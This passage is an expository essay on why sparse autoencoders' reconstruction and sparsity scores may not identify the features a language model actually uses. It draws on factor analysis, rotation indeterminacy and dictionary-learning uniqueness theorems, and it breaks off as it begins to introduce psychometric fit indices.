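# Why good reconstruction and sparsity scores may not predict faithful feature decompositions

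## What a feature decomposition is and what would make it faithful

A feature decomposition rewrites a neural network's internal activity as a sum of simpler parts. Each part should stand for one thing the network represents, for example that a text is in French or that a number in it is a date. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want such decompositions because the raw activity is hard to read. Since 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns a large set of parts and describes each piece of activity with only a few of them.

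Nobody has a list of the parts a language model uses, so researchers mostly grade an SAE on how accurately it rebuilds the activity and how few parts it needs each time. But many different sets of parts can add up to nearly the same total, so these scores may not distinguish the parts the model uses from other sets. Psychologists had the same problem about a century ago, when they began to explain scores on batteries of tests by a few hidden abilities. Their mathematics is close enough to that of the SAE to make the comparison useful.

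### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. One can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many SAE experiments, each activation has 2,304 numbers.

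The obvious place to look for meaning is the single entry. In some layers each entry is the output of one neuron, and some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image. Many others seem to respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked with directions instead. On their account a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever is present, each multiplied by a strength:

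$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of the $j$-th true feature and $a_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. For example, at the token "Canada", the sum might include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *Sparse but Wrong*). This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. It probably does not cover everything. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) argues that some representations need several dimensions at once. For instance, the days of the week form a circle in the small language model GPT-2.

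A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in a tiny network trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

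Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. If features seldom occur together, the network can remove most of these false readings by subtracting a small constant and setting any negative results to zero. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, which is why methods for undoing it look for sparse descriptions.

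Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks contain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that the classic examples of muddled neurons had more ordinary causes than superposition. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative outputs are treated separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. The results in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* are more mixed. For 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026)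 measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the number rose about twentyfold.

If Cammarata is right, the case for SAEs is weaker but does not disappear. Neurons in this sense exist only in certain blocks of a model. The residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, has no neurons, and researchers train many of their SAEs there. A set of neurons is also a decomposition, so anyone who relies on it faces the same questions about whether its parts are the right ones.

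### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE does two things to an activation $x$. Its encoder turns $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, one for each latent, most of them zero. Its decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ forces most entries of $z$ to zero, the two $W$s are tables of learned weights, and the two $b$s are learned constants. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and the columns together make up the dictionary. A latent fires on an input when its entry in $z$ is above zero. So the decoder's output is a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions, the same form that the superposition account gives the activation. The hope is that training will align the dictionary directions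 with the $f_j$, which requires a large dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, 32 for every dimension of the activation.

In the original version training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the latents (the L1 penalty), and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction the SAE should give up for sparsity. True features do not enter the formula anywhere.

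Ideally, training would penalise the number of active latents. That number changes in jumps, which makes it awkward to minimise by gradient descent, so the L1 penalty takes its place. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this penalty also pulls every positive value towards zero, including the values of latents that ought to be on. Much of the later work tries to avoid this, and five variants recur in the literature.

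- The ReLU SAE is the original, with an encoder that sets negative values to zero and a loss that includes the L1 penalty.
- The TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input, zeroes the rest, and needs no sparsity penalty.
- The BatchTopK SAE keeps the $b \times k$ largest values across a batch of $b$ inputs, so that one input can use more latents than another.
- The JumpReLU SAE gives latents a threshold, passes values above it unchanged and zeroes everything below.
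- The Matryoshka SAE changes the loss: it asks nested portions of the dictionary, from small to large, each to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

The word *feature* can mean a neuron, a direction, an element of an SAE's dictionary or a node in a circuit, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). This ambiguity is a problem here because calling an SAE's units "features" assumes what needs to be proved. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the units latents to distinguish them from true features. A true feature is a variable that the data were built from or that the network computes with, and a latent may or may not match one.

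### Explained variance, L0 and the usual plot

The number of latents that fire on an input, averaged over inputs, is the SAE's L0. Reconstruction has several measures, of which explained variance is the most common:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always predicting the average activation. An SAE that does no better than that scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. A score of 0.71 means 29% of the variation is missing from the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues report the same ratio as a normalised error, without subtracting it from 1.

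Reconstruction error and L0 have to be read together, since an SAE can nearly always lower its error by activating more latents. To compare two methods, researchers train several SAEs with each at different values of L0 and plot error against L0. The method with the lower curve is judged better. Gao and colleagues used such a plot to show that TopK SAEs have lower error than ReLU SAEs at the same L0, by a margin that grows with the size of the dictionary.

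The same paper describes an extreme case, an SAE with an unlimited number of latents, one for every activation that could occur. It could reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent, which is the best possible score on both axes, but its dictionary would just be a list of the data. Real dictionaries are far smaller, but the example shows that a better position on the plot does not always mean better latents. There is also evidence from ordinary SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from known features of very unequal frequency, and three of the four types of SAE they trained recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

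Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" in *SAEBench*, but doing well on it may not even be necessary. In their comparison of architectures, the Matryoshka SAE did worse than TopK and BatchTopK on the curve but better on most of the tests of whether latents separate distinct concepts, so a researcher who screened methods by the curve could have rejected the more useful one. Judging SAEs by the curve also treats the choice of L0 as a preference. If a network has, on average, a definite number of true features active at once, an SAE with a much lower L0 cannot represent them all separately, however well it reconstructs.

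### The factor model

Suppose a school gives every pupil six tests, three of language and three of mathematics. Scores within each group tend to rise and fall together. Factor analysis accounts for the pattern with hidden variables, the factors, which here might be a verbal and a numerical ability. In the general form given by Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems*, the model amounts to

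$$X = \Lambda \xi + \varepsilon$$

where $X$ holds one pupil's scores, $\xi$ the pupil's standing on each factor, and $\varepsilon$ the noise peculiar to each test. The table $\Lambda$ holds the loadings: how heavily each factor enters each test.

Most of this example maps onto the decoder. A pupil corresponds to an input, the six scores to the entries of the activation, a factor to a latent, a column of loadings to that latent's direction, and the noise to the reconstruction error. Both methods explain many observed numbers as weighted sums of hidden ones, and both must learn the weights and the hidden numbers from the same data.

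A factor analyst wants fewer factors than tests (two for six in the example), whereas an SAE has more latents than the activation has entries, often many times more. The two methods also differ in what they make sparse. Factor analysts look for sparse loadings, so that each factor affects few tests and can be named by looking at which ones, though every pupil still has some score on every factor. An SAE instead makes $z$ sparse, so any one input involves few latents, but a latent's direction may have a non-zero entry in every dimension. SAEs don't look for sparse directions because a short list of entries would explain nothing, since entry 1,507 of the residual stream has no meaning before the analysis begins, as "vocabulary test" does.

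The factor model and the SAE also differ in what they fit. The factor model implies a table of covariances among the tests, $\Lambda\Phi\Lambda' + \Omega$, where $\Phi$ describes how the factors vary together and $\Omega$ holds the noise variances. Analysts judge the model by how well this table matches the observed one, which they can do without estimating any individual pupil's abilities. An SAE must produce a value of every latent for every input, so it specifies when each hidden variable is active, which the basic factor model can leave open.

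The two methods are most alike in why they need a preference for sparsity. In factor analysis, infinitely many sets of factors, each a mixture (a *rotation*) of the others, fit the test scores equally well. Thurstone's rule of simple structure is to choose the set in which each test depends on few factors. In an SAE, the preference for few active latents serves the same purpose.

### Three claims about a decomposition

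A researcher who calls an SAE's latents the features of a network may be making as many as three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the latents have the right directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) calls this direction recovery. A true feature meets this standard if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity with the feature's direction above a chosen cutoff. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. A stronger claim is that the latents also fire when the true features are present. The paper calls this activation recovery and measures it with the F1 score, which combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and which equals 1 only if both shares do.

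The strongest claim is that the network computes with these variables, which is what it means to call a decomposition *faithful*. The post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in a layer's outputs, from features of the model, which the model's later steps use. One of its examples is a layer of ten neurons that jointly approximate the square of a number. The next step uses one combination of the ten outputs. The other nine independent directions are by-products, but they also vary from input to input, and an SAE trained on the ten outputs cannot distinguish them from the useful one.

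A made-up example shows how much the claims can differ. A small network calculates a shop's delivery charges. At one layer, its activation has two entries, the number of books in an order and the number of lamps. The next layer adds them and multiplies the total by a flat rate per item. Of 1,000 orders, 100 contain books, a different 100 contain lamps, and the other 800 are downloads that need no delivery. Someone trains a JumpReLU SAE with two latents, whose directions are exactly (1, 0) and (0, 1).

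The directions match the two variables behind the data perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 1. But suppose the threshold of the book latent has settled at 1.5. The latent then fires on the 40 orders that contain more than one book and does not fire on the 60 that contain exactly one. The second claim is therefore false, because the latent misses 60 of the 100 orders that contain books. It has no false positives, so its F1 is 0.57.

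If the threshold is lowered to zero, both latents fire exactly when they should, explained variance is 1, and L0 is only 0.2. The third claim still fails, because the next layer uses the total number of items, not the separate numbers of books and lamps. Replacing a book with a lamp changes both latents but leaves the charge the same. A quick causal test would not have exposed the problem, because adding 1 to the book latent raises the total and therefore the charge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, requires a feature to be causally relevant to its concept as well as predictive of it. That requirement is sensible, but an effect on the output does not show that a latent is the variable the model uses.

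### Whether there is one correct set

All three claims depend on the network having features for the latents to match. A network may not have one definite set of features, and researchers have not agreed on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, which is too broad, and as any property that people can understand, which excludes properties that a network has discovered and people have not. They leaned towards a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular.

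Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs converge on a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They took latents from larger SAEs trained on GPT-2 and inserted them into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse by duplicating what was already there, and some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once. Leask and colleagues then trained another SAE on the dictionary directions, which split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

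These findings are about SAEs, and a network could have a definite set of features that SAEs fail to find. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such a set exists. Peng and colleagues argue that it does. They trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors, and found that about 70% of the latents in SAEs with about 4,000 latents had a match in every larger size they tried. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that latents are arbitrary products of dictionary size. But this stability bears more on the first two claims than on the third, because a regularity in the data would reappear at every size whether or not the network used it.

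Whether a latent is faithful may also depend on which of the network's computations we are asking about. Suppose the shop stocks a thousand products, and the network has a second component that chooses the packaging for each product. A dictionary with one latent per product suits the packaging component, but it makes the delivery charge seem to depend on a thousand small connections, when the network computes it from one number, the total. Adding a latent for the total does not help, because the latents' sum would then count every item twice.

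## Whether fit and sparsity can single out one answer

Suppose a network has one correct set of features. A researcher can use reconstruction and sparsity to identify it only if no other set does as well on both. Whether that holds depends on the data and the assumptions one makes about them. Factor analysts worked out much of the answer long before SAEs existed.

### The freedom to rotate

Take four tests, two verbal and two numerical, and two uncorrelated abilities. Each test has a loading of 0.8 on one ability and none on the other:

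$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

If every test and ability has variance 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. This sum is 0.64 for two tests of the same kind and zero for a verbal test and a numerical one.

Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. Verbal ability $v$ and numerical ability $n$ give way to a general factor, $g = (v+n)/\sqrt{2}$, and a contrast, $c = (v-n)/\sqrt{2}$, which is high in pupils who are better with words than with numbers. The loadings become

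$$\Lambda R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.57 & 0.57 \\ 0.57 & 0.57 \\ 0.57 & -0.57 \\ 0.57 & -0.57 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every loading is now 0.57 in size, but the implied correlations are still 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 within a subject and 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 between subjects. Rotating by any other angle would also preserve them, because a rotation matrix $R$ cancels out of the product: $(\Lambda R)(\Lambda R)' = \Lambda RR'\Lambda' = \Lambda\Lambda'$. Testing more pupils would not help choose between these versions, since they all imply exactly the same correlations.

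Both pairs of factors fit the data perfectly, but simple structure selects the verbal and numerical factors because four of their loadings are zero, while the general factor and the contrast have no zero loadings. Yet pupils may actually differ in general ability and in a leaning towards words or numbers, with both affecting every test. In that case, simple structure selects the wrong factors.

### Rules for choosing a rotation

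Thurstone had reasons for his rule beyond convenience. He thought some mental abilities were likely to play no part in some tests, just as differences in eyesight play no part in judging musical pitch. He also wanted a test's loadings to stay the same when a researcher moves it to another battery that measures the same abilities. Loadings on unrotated factors don't stay the same, because adding six numerical tests to the battery, for example, shifts the leading factor towards numerical ability. Finally, a rotation with many near-zero loadings seldom exists by chance, so finding one is some evidence of real structure. Thurstone tried the rule on data with known answers, including measurements of boxes. Still, all these reasons rest on a belief about how abilities work, which researchers cannot confirm from the correlations.

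Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958 and which is still the most popular rotation method, turns the preference into a number to maximise. For $J$ tests and $K$ factors it is

$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_{jk}^4 - \left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_{jk}^2\right)^2\right]$$

The bracketed term is the variance of the squared loadings in one column. It is large when a factor has some big loadings and many near zero. In the four-test example, $V$ is about 0.20 for the verbal and numerical factors. It is zero for the general factor and the contrast, whose squared loadings are all equal.

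Varimax is one way of measuring sparsity, and others can give different answers. Liu and colleagues constructed an example with seven tests and two factors, where four tests depend on one factor and three on both. They compared two criteria, the sum of the absolute loadings and the sum of their square roots. The square-root criterion is lowest at the true loadings. The absolute-value criterion is lowest at a different rotation, which fits equally well but has fewer zeros. In their other simulations and in real data, Liu and colleagues found that the two criteria usually gave similar results.

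The problem is more general for smooth criteria such as varimax, which barely distinguish a loading of zero from one close to zero. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for many sparse loading patterns, optimizing such a criterion leads away from the true loadings even when the search starts there. The size of the error depends on the true loadings, so nobody can estimate it from the data and subtract it. Under certain assumptions about the loadings, the error shrinks as the number of tests grows. The varimax estimates in the paper's simulation were fairly accurate despite the error.

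### When the data do fix the axes

Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that the information in a data set beyond its correlations is often enough to choose a rotation. They start from James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that the joint distribution of independent variables stays the same under every rotation only if the variables are Gaussian, meaning they follow the bell curve. A scatter plot of two independent Gaussian abilities with equal spread is a round cloud, which has no natural axes. If the abilities are independent and usually zero, the plot is a cross whose arms show the axes.

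In the example of the four tests, suppose most pupils are exactly average in both subjects and a few stand out in one. Then $g$ and $c$ are equal for a pupil who stands out only in verbal ability, and equal in size but opposite in sign for one who stands out only in numerical ability. They are uncorrelated but far from independent, because one is hardly ever non-zero without the other. An analyst who assumes independent factors can therefore reject them. If $g$ and $c$ were instead the independent, sparse variables, the cross would lie along their axes and the same reasoning would select them, regardless of which pair better met the simple-structure criterion.

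Rohe and Zeng prove that, given unlimited data, varimax recovers the factors, apart from order and sign, if they are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Any factor that is zero more than five-sixths of the time is sparse enough to have such tails. They apply varimax to people's scores on the leading principal components as well as to the loadings. Thurstone looked for "radial streaks" in plots of the factors, which on this account tested the heavy-tail assumption that makes rotation meaningful. Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in data recording which words appear in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, and varimax lined them up with the axes.

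This result is the best reason to hope that sparsity can identify a network's features, because those features are also zero on most inputs if the superposition account is right. But the proof applies only when the factors are independent, and features such as "Canada" and "North America" are not. It also covers only models with no more factors than observed variables.

Raymond Cattell had proposed another solution in 1944 that needs neither sparse loadings nor sparse factors. His method of parallel proportional profiles uses two data sets in which the same factors vary by different amounts. Suppose pupils at a second school take the four tests, and their verbal abilities are twice as spread out as at the first school, while their numerical abilities have the same spread. On the verbal and numerical axes, the verbal column of loadings doubles and the numerical column stays the same. On the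 rotated axes, no such rescaling can reproduce the second school's results, because $g$ and $c$ now have a correlation of 0.6. If the spread of the general factor had changed instead, rescaling would have worked only on the rotated axes. The method requires factors that are uncorrelated in both data sets and that change in different proportions. If both abilities doubled in spread, rescaling would work for every rotation.

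### Why known loadings do not fix the scores

Choosing a rotation settles the loadings but not each pupil's abilities. The model explains four test scores with six hidden numbers (two abilities and four noise terms), so the scores can't determine all six. In the example, the best linear prediction from the two verbal tests captures 78% of the variance in verbal ability. The remaining 22% can come from any variable with that variance that is uncorrelated with the tests and with the other ability. Adding such a variable to the prediction gives one set of verbal ability scores, and subtracting it gives another. Both sets satisfy the model exactly, but their correlation is only 0.56.

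Psychometricians call this factor score indeterminacy. It shrinks as more tests are added. With 20 verbal tests of the same quality, the lowest possible correlation between two valid sets of scores is about 0.95. An SAE has a similar problem even without noise because it has more latents than the activation has entries, so a researcher could know the dictionary perfectly and still not know which latents should fire.

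### Dictionaries with more directions than dimensions

Suppose a dictionary has three directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal between them. The activation (1, 1) could be the first two directions at strength 1 each, or the diagonal alone at strength 1.41. An overcomplete dictionary (one with more directions than dimensions) can produce the same activation from infinitely many codes (lists of strengths). These codes all fit the activation equally well, so only sparsity can distinguish them.

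The spark condition describes when it can. Let $A$ be a dictionary of $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions, and allow at most $k$ of them to be active at once. The condition is that

$$A a_1 = A a_2 \;\Rightarrow\; a_1 = a_2 \quad \text{for all codes } a_1, a_2 \text{ with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

This is the same as requiring any $2k$ directions in the dictionary to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If two sparse codes gave the same activation, their difference would be a code with at most $2k$ non-zero entries that produced the zero vector. The three directions in the plane satisfy the condition for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$. The condition is not very demanding when $n$ is at least $2k$, because almost every dictionary then satisfies it.

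The spark condition makes the code unique for a given dictionary, but it does not make the dictionary itself unique. Suppose two true features only ever occur together, with varying strengths. Their sum always lies in the plane through their two directions, and any other two directions in that plane can reproduce it, also with two active at a time. This is the rotation problem confined to one plane. It goes away only if the features also occur apart, in enough different combinations.

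Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein gave the first general proof in 2006. They required $k+1$ samples of every combination of $k$ features, and they considered only alternative dictionaries that also satisfy the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed the restriction on alternative dictionaries. Under their conditions, any method that reconstructs every sample perfectly using $m$ latents, with at most $k$ active per sample, has found the true dictionary and codes, apart from order and scale.

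However, $k+1$ samples of every combination come to about $10^{98}$ for 4,096 features with 40 active at a time, a realistic size for a small SAE. Far fewer may be enough in practice. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested a classical dictionary-learning algorithm on artificial data with 100 features, ten active at a time. With 1,000 samples, the algorithm's codes reached a correlation of about 0.98 with the true ones, although $k+1$ samples of every combination would be about $2 \times 10^{14}$. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) proved that the number of samples need only grow in proportion to the number of features if a fixed share of the strengths is zero and the samples are well spread. The proof applies only to dictionaries with exactly as many directions as dimensions, so it does not cover superposition.

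*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) comes closer to the conditions of real data. It allows noise and shows that the error in the recovered dictionary grows at most in proportion to the noise. It also doesn't require every combination of features to occur. The result holds if no other feature appears in all the combinations containing a given feature, the pattern of combinations is somewhat regular, and each combination has many samples. For example, if nine features are arranged in a three-by-three square, the six rows and columns are enough, instead of all 84 possible combinations of three.

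The theorem's guarantee also weakens when the dictionary is too large. In the square, where each feature belongs to two combinations, the guarantee covers one fewer feature for each surplus latent, and it covers none once the dictionary is twice the true size. SAE researchers do not know the true number of features, and they often make the dictionary as large as their budget allows.

### What the theory proves for SAEs

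These theorems describe ideal solutions, regardless of how they are found. Since 2025, several groups have studied the SAE's own loss and training. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an SAE that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and has no sparsity penalty. It proves that the true directions are the SAE's unique best solution if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, no two features' directions are less than 90 degrees apart, and the features are so sparse that two almost never occur together.

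When features do occur together, the SAE can have the right directions and still return the wrong code. In one of the paper's examples, an activation with two entries is built from three features. The first feature points along one axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. With strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This code reconstructs the activation perfectly with two latents instead of three, so it scores better than the true code on the usual measures. But it omits one feature and shrinks the strongest to a fifth of its true strength. No other method could do better from this activation alone, because opposite directions violate the spark condition.

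*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves a more pessimistic result. It approximates the loss by counting only inputs with a single true feature present, which is reasonable when features are very sparse. This approximate loss is zero whenever the SAE maps each true direction back to itself, and an SAE with more latents than true features can do so in many ways. In the paper's illustration with four true features, the loss is practically zero even though no learned direction matches a true one.

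This result is compatible with Hillar and Sommer's, which requires only one sample per feature when features occur singly, because they also limit a rival dictionary to one active direction per sample. The zero-loss condition lets an SAE use several latents for one feature. The zero-loss result is therefore more a warning about reconstruction alone than about reconstruction at the right sparsity. In the same paper's simulation, TopK SAEs recovered 84.9% of the features.

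Other results are positive. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) designed a training algorithm that controls how often each latent fires by adjusting its bias, the constant added before the threshold. They proved that a simplified version of the algorithm recovers all the true features if every activation is a sparse sum of them with non-negative strengths and some further conditions hold. The proof does not cover the improved version that they ran on language models.

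*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which two SAEs trained separately on the same kind of data must end up nearly the same. Both must have low reconstruction error on practically every input, the latents that fire on either of any two inputs must have nearly perpendicular directions, and the combinations of latents must be varied enough. These conditions do not refer to the true features, so the solution on which both SAEs agree could still be wrong. If the conditions fail and training runs disagree, at most one run can be right. The paper also proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee that the same latents fire, because for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but makes different latents fire.

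### How training can miss an answer that the data fix

Even if the data determine the features, training may not find them. Tang and colleagues give a minimal example. Two features point in perpendicular directions, and the SAE has two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. Suppose the first latent fires for both features and points halfway between them, while the second never fires. Then no small change to the encoder alone reduces the loss, and neither does any change to the decoder alone, so training can get stuck at what Tang and colleagues call a spurious partial minimum. They prove that every assignment of features to latents has such a minimum, provided that an encoder can produce the assignment and that at least one latent is assigned more than one feature.

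These minima have a higher loss than the true solution, so in principle one could detect them from the reconstruction score. But nobody knows what loss the true features would achieve on a real network. Restarting latents that never fire can help training escape these minima, and it lowered the final loss of an SAE that Tang and colleagues trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

An experiment in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the loss of accuracy can be. The artificial data had 100 features in 80 dimensions, five active at a time, with random directions that almost certainly satisfy the spark condition. An ordinary TopK SAE learned directions whose average cosine similarity with the true ones was only 0.48. A variant that learns its latents in a fixed order reached 0.81 on the same data, with less than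 a third of the reconstruction error. The experiment used 100,000 samples, about 4,500 times fewer than the guarantee of Aharon and colleagues requires, but the variant's result shows that these samples contained most of the information the ordinary SAE missed.

The encoder is another weak point, because finding the best sparse code requires comparing combinations of directions, and an SAE's encoder only takes weighted sums of the activation's entries and applies a threshold. If three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, an encoder that measures the activation along each direction gets 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and keeps a single latent at 0.3. That latent does not reproduce the activation, but strengths of 0.4 and 0.2 on the first two directions would do so exactly. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*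 (2024) proves that an encoder of this kind always falls short of the best codes when it has to recover sparse features from fewer dimensions than there are features. Researchers call this shortfall the amortisation gap, because the encoder learns one quick rule for all inputs instead of solving for each input's code separately.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main problem with SAEs is the dictionary, not the encoder. They compared SAEs with an iterative solver that searches for the best code for each input. With the true dictionary, the solver's codes could be used to predict whether a chosen feature was strongly active with about 97% accuracy, on feature combinations absent from training and with up to 10,000 features. With an SAE's dictionary, the solver did little better than the SAE's own encoder.

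Nelson and colleagues' results are consistent with these, though they seem opposite. On artificial data, their ordinary TopK SAEs learned very different dictionaries from run to run, and a solver hardly improved the agreement between codes. Those data included negative strengths, which a TopK latent cannot represent. When latents could take negative values, the dictionaries agreed well, and the encoder then limited the agreement between codes. The overlap between the sets of latents that fired in two runs was 0.49 with the usual encoder and 0.91 with a solver. An encoder that refines its answer in five steps raised it to nearly 1. So a better encoder helps the codes agree only when the dictionary is already good. On activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder improved reconstruction but made the codes agree less.

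### Judging the assumptions for a given network

No test can show that a network meets all these conditions, because most of them concern the true features, which nobody can observe. But some are implausible for language models, and researchers can partly check others.

The requirement that two features almost never occur together is the easiest to reject, because even a single token such as "Canada" can involve several features at once. The requirement of low reconstruction error is also doubtful. Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAEs left a squared error of 0.166, about a sixth of the total, on Pythia-160M activations scaled to length 1. The uniqueness theorems allow for small errors but guarantee little when the error is this large.

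Whether activations have enough dimensions to recover the features depends on the recovery method. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if a network has a million features with 100 active at once, a solver needs activations with about 920 dimensions, while a purely linear readout needs about 20,000. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304. With those numbers of features, its activations could determine the features even though no linear probe could read them all accurately.

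The requirement that features occur in varied combinations probably fails for some features in any language model. If every combination containing "Canada" also contains "North America", the data violate Garfinkle and Hillar's conditions. A researcher then cannot use the data to tell the direction for "Canada" from the sum of the two directions. A researcher can look for such pairs by labelling a sample of inputs with known concepts and counting how often one concept occurs without the other. Counting how often latents fire together is less reliable, because an SAE may already have merged the features.

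Researchers can also check for heavy tails as Thurstone did, by plotting pairs of principal components and looking for streaks. The plot should use the original activations, because an SAE's latents will look sparse simply from being trained to be. A lack of streaks is weaker evidence than their presence, because a sum of many independent features looks roughly Gaussian along most directions even if each feature is sparse.

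Nelson and colleagues directly measure whether a trained SAE's dictionary determines its codes. They take a set $S$ of latents that compete to explain an input, such as the $2k$ with the largest values before the sparsity step. They sum each latent's squared cosine similarities with the others, then average these totals over $S$. The result is zero if the directions are perpendicular and grows as they overlap. It was 0.183 for their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and fell to 0.114 when they penalised overlap during training. A low value suggests that the dictionary leaves little doubt about which latents should fire, but it is not evidence that the directions are the true ones.

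Some features may not have unique directions. GPT-2 represents the days of the week on a circle. Two perpendicular axes at any angle can describe this circle, and so can seven directions, one for each day. Sparsity favours the seven directions, but the network may use the position on the circle. Activations alone cannot show which it uses. The network's operations can sometimes help, since a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions.

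## How fit indices in psychometrics can favour wrong models

All rotations of a solution fit equally well, so psychologists cannot use fit to choose among them. They do use fit to choose between models that differ in, for instance, how many abilities they include or which tests each ability affects. For this they rely mainly on fit indices, but decades of simulations have shown several ways a wrong model can score well.

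### What a fit index measures

To test a model that specifies which factors affect which tests, software adjusts the loadings and other free parameters until the implied correlations are as close as possible to the observed ones, and reports the remaining gap as a statistic, $\chi^2$. For a correct model, $\chi^2$ is on average equal to the degrees of freedom ($df$), the number of distinct variances and covariances in the data minus the number of free parameters. For a wrong model, it grows with the number of people tested. No model of human abilities is exactly right, so a large enough study will reject every candidate. Psychologists therefore developed indices of how wrong a model is. Two of the most common are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

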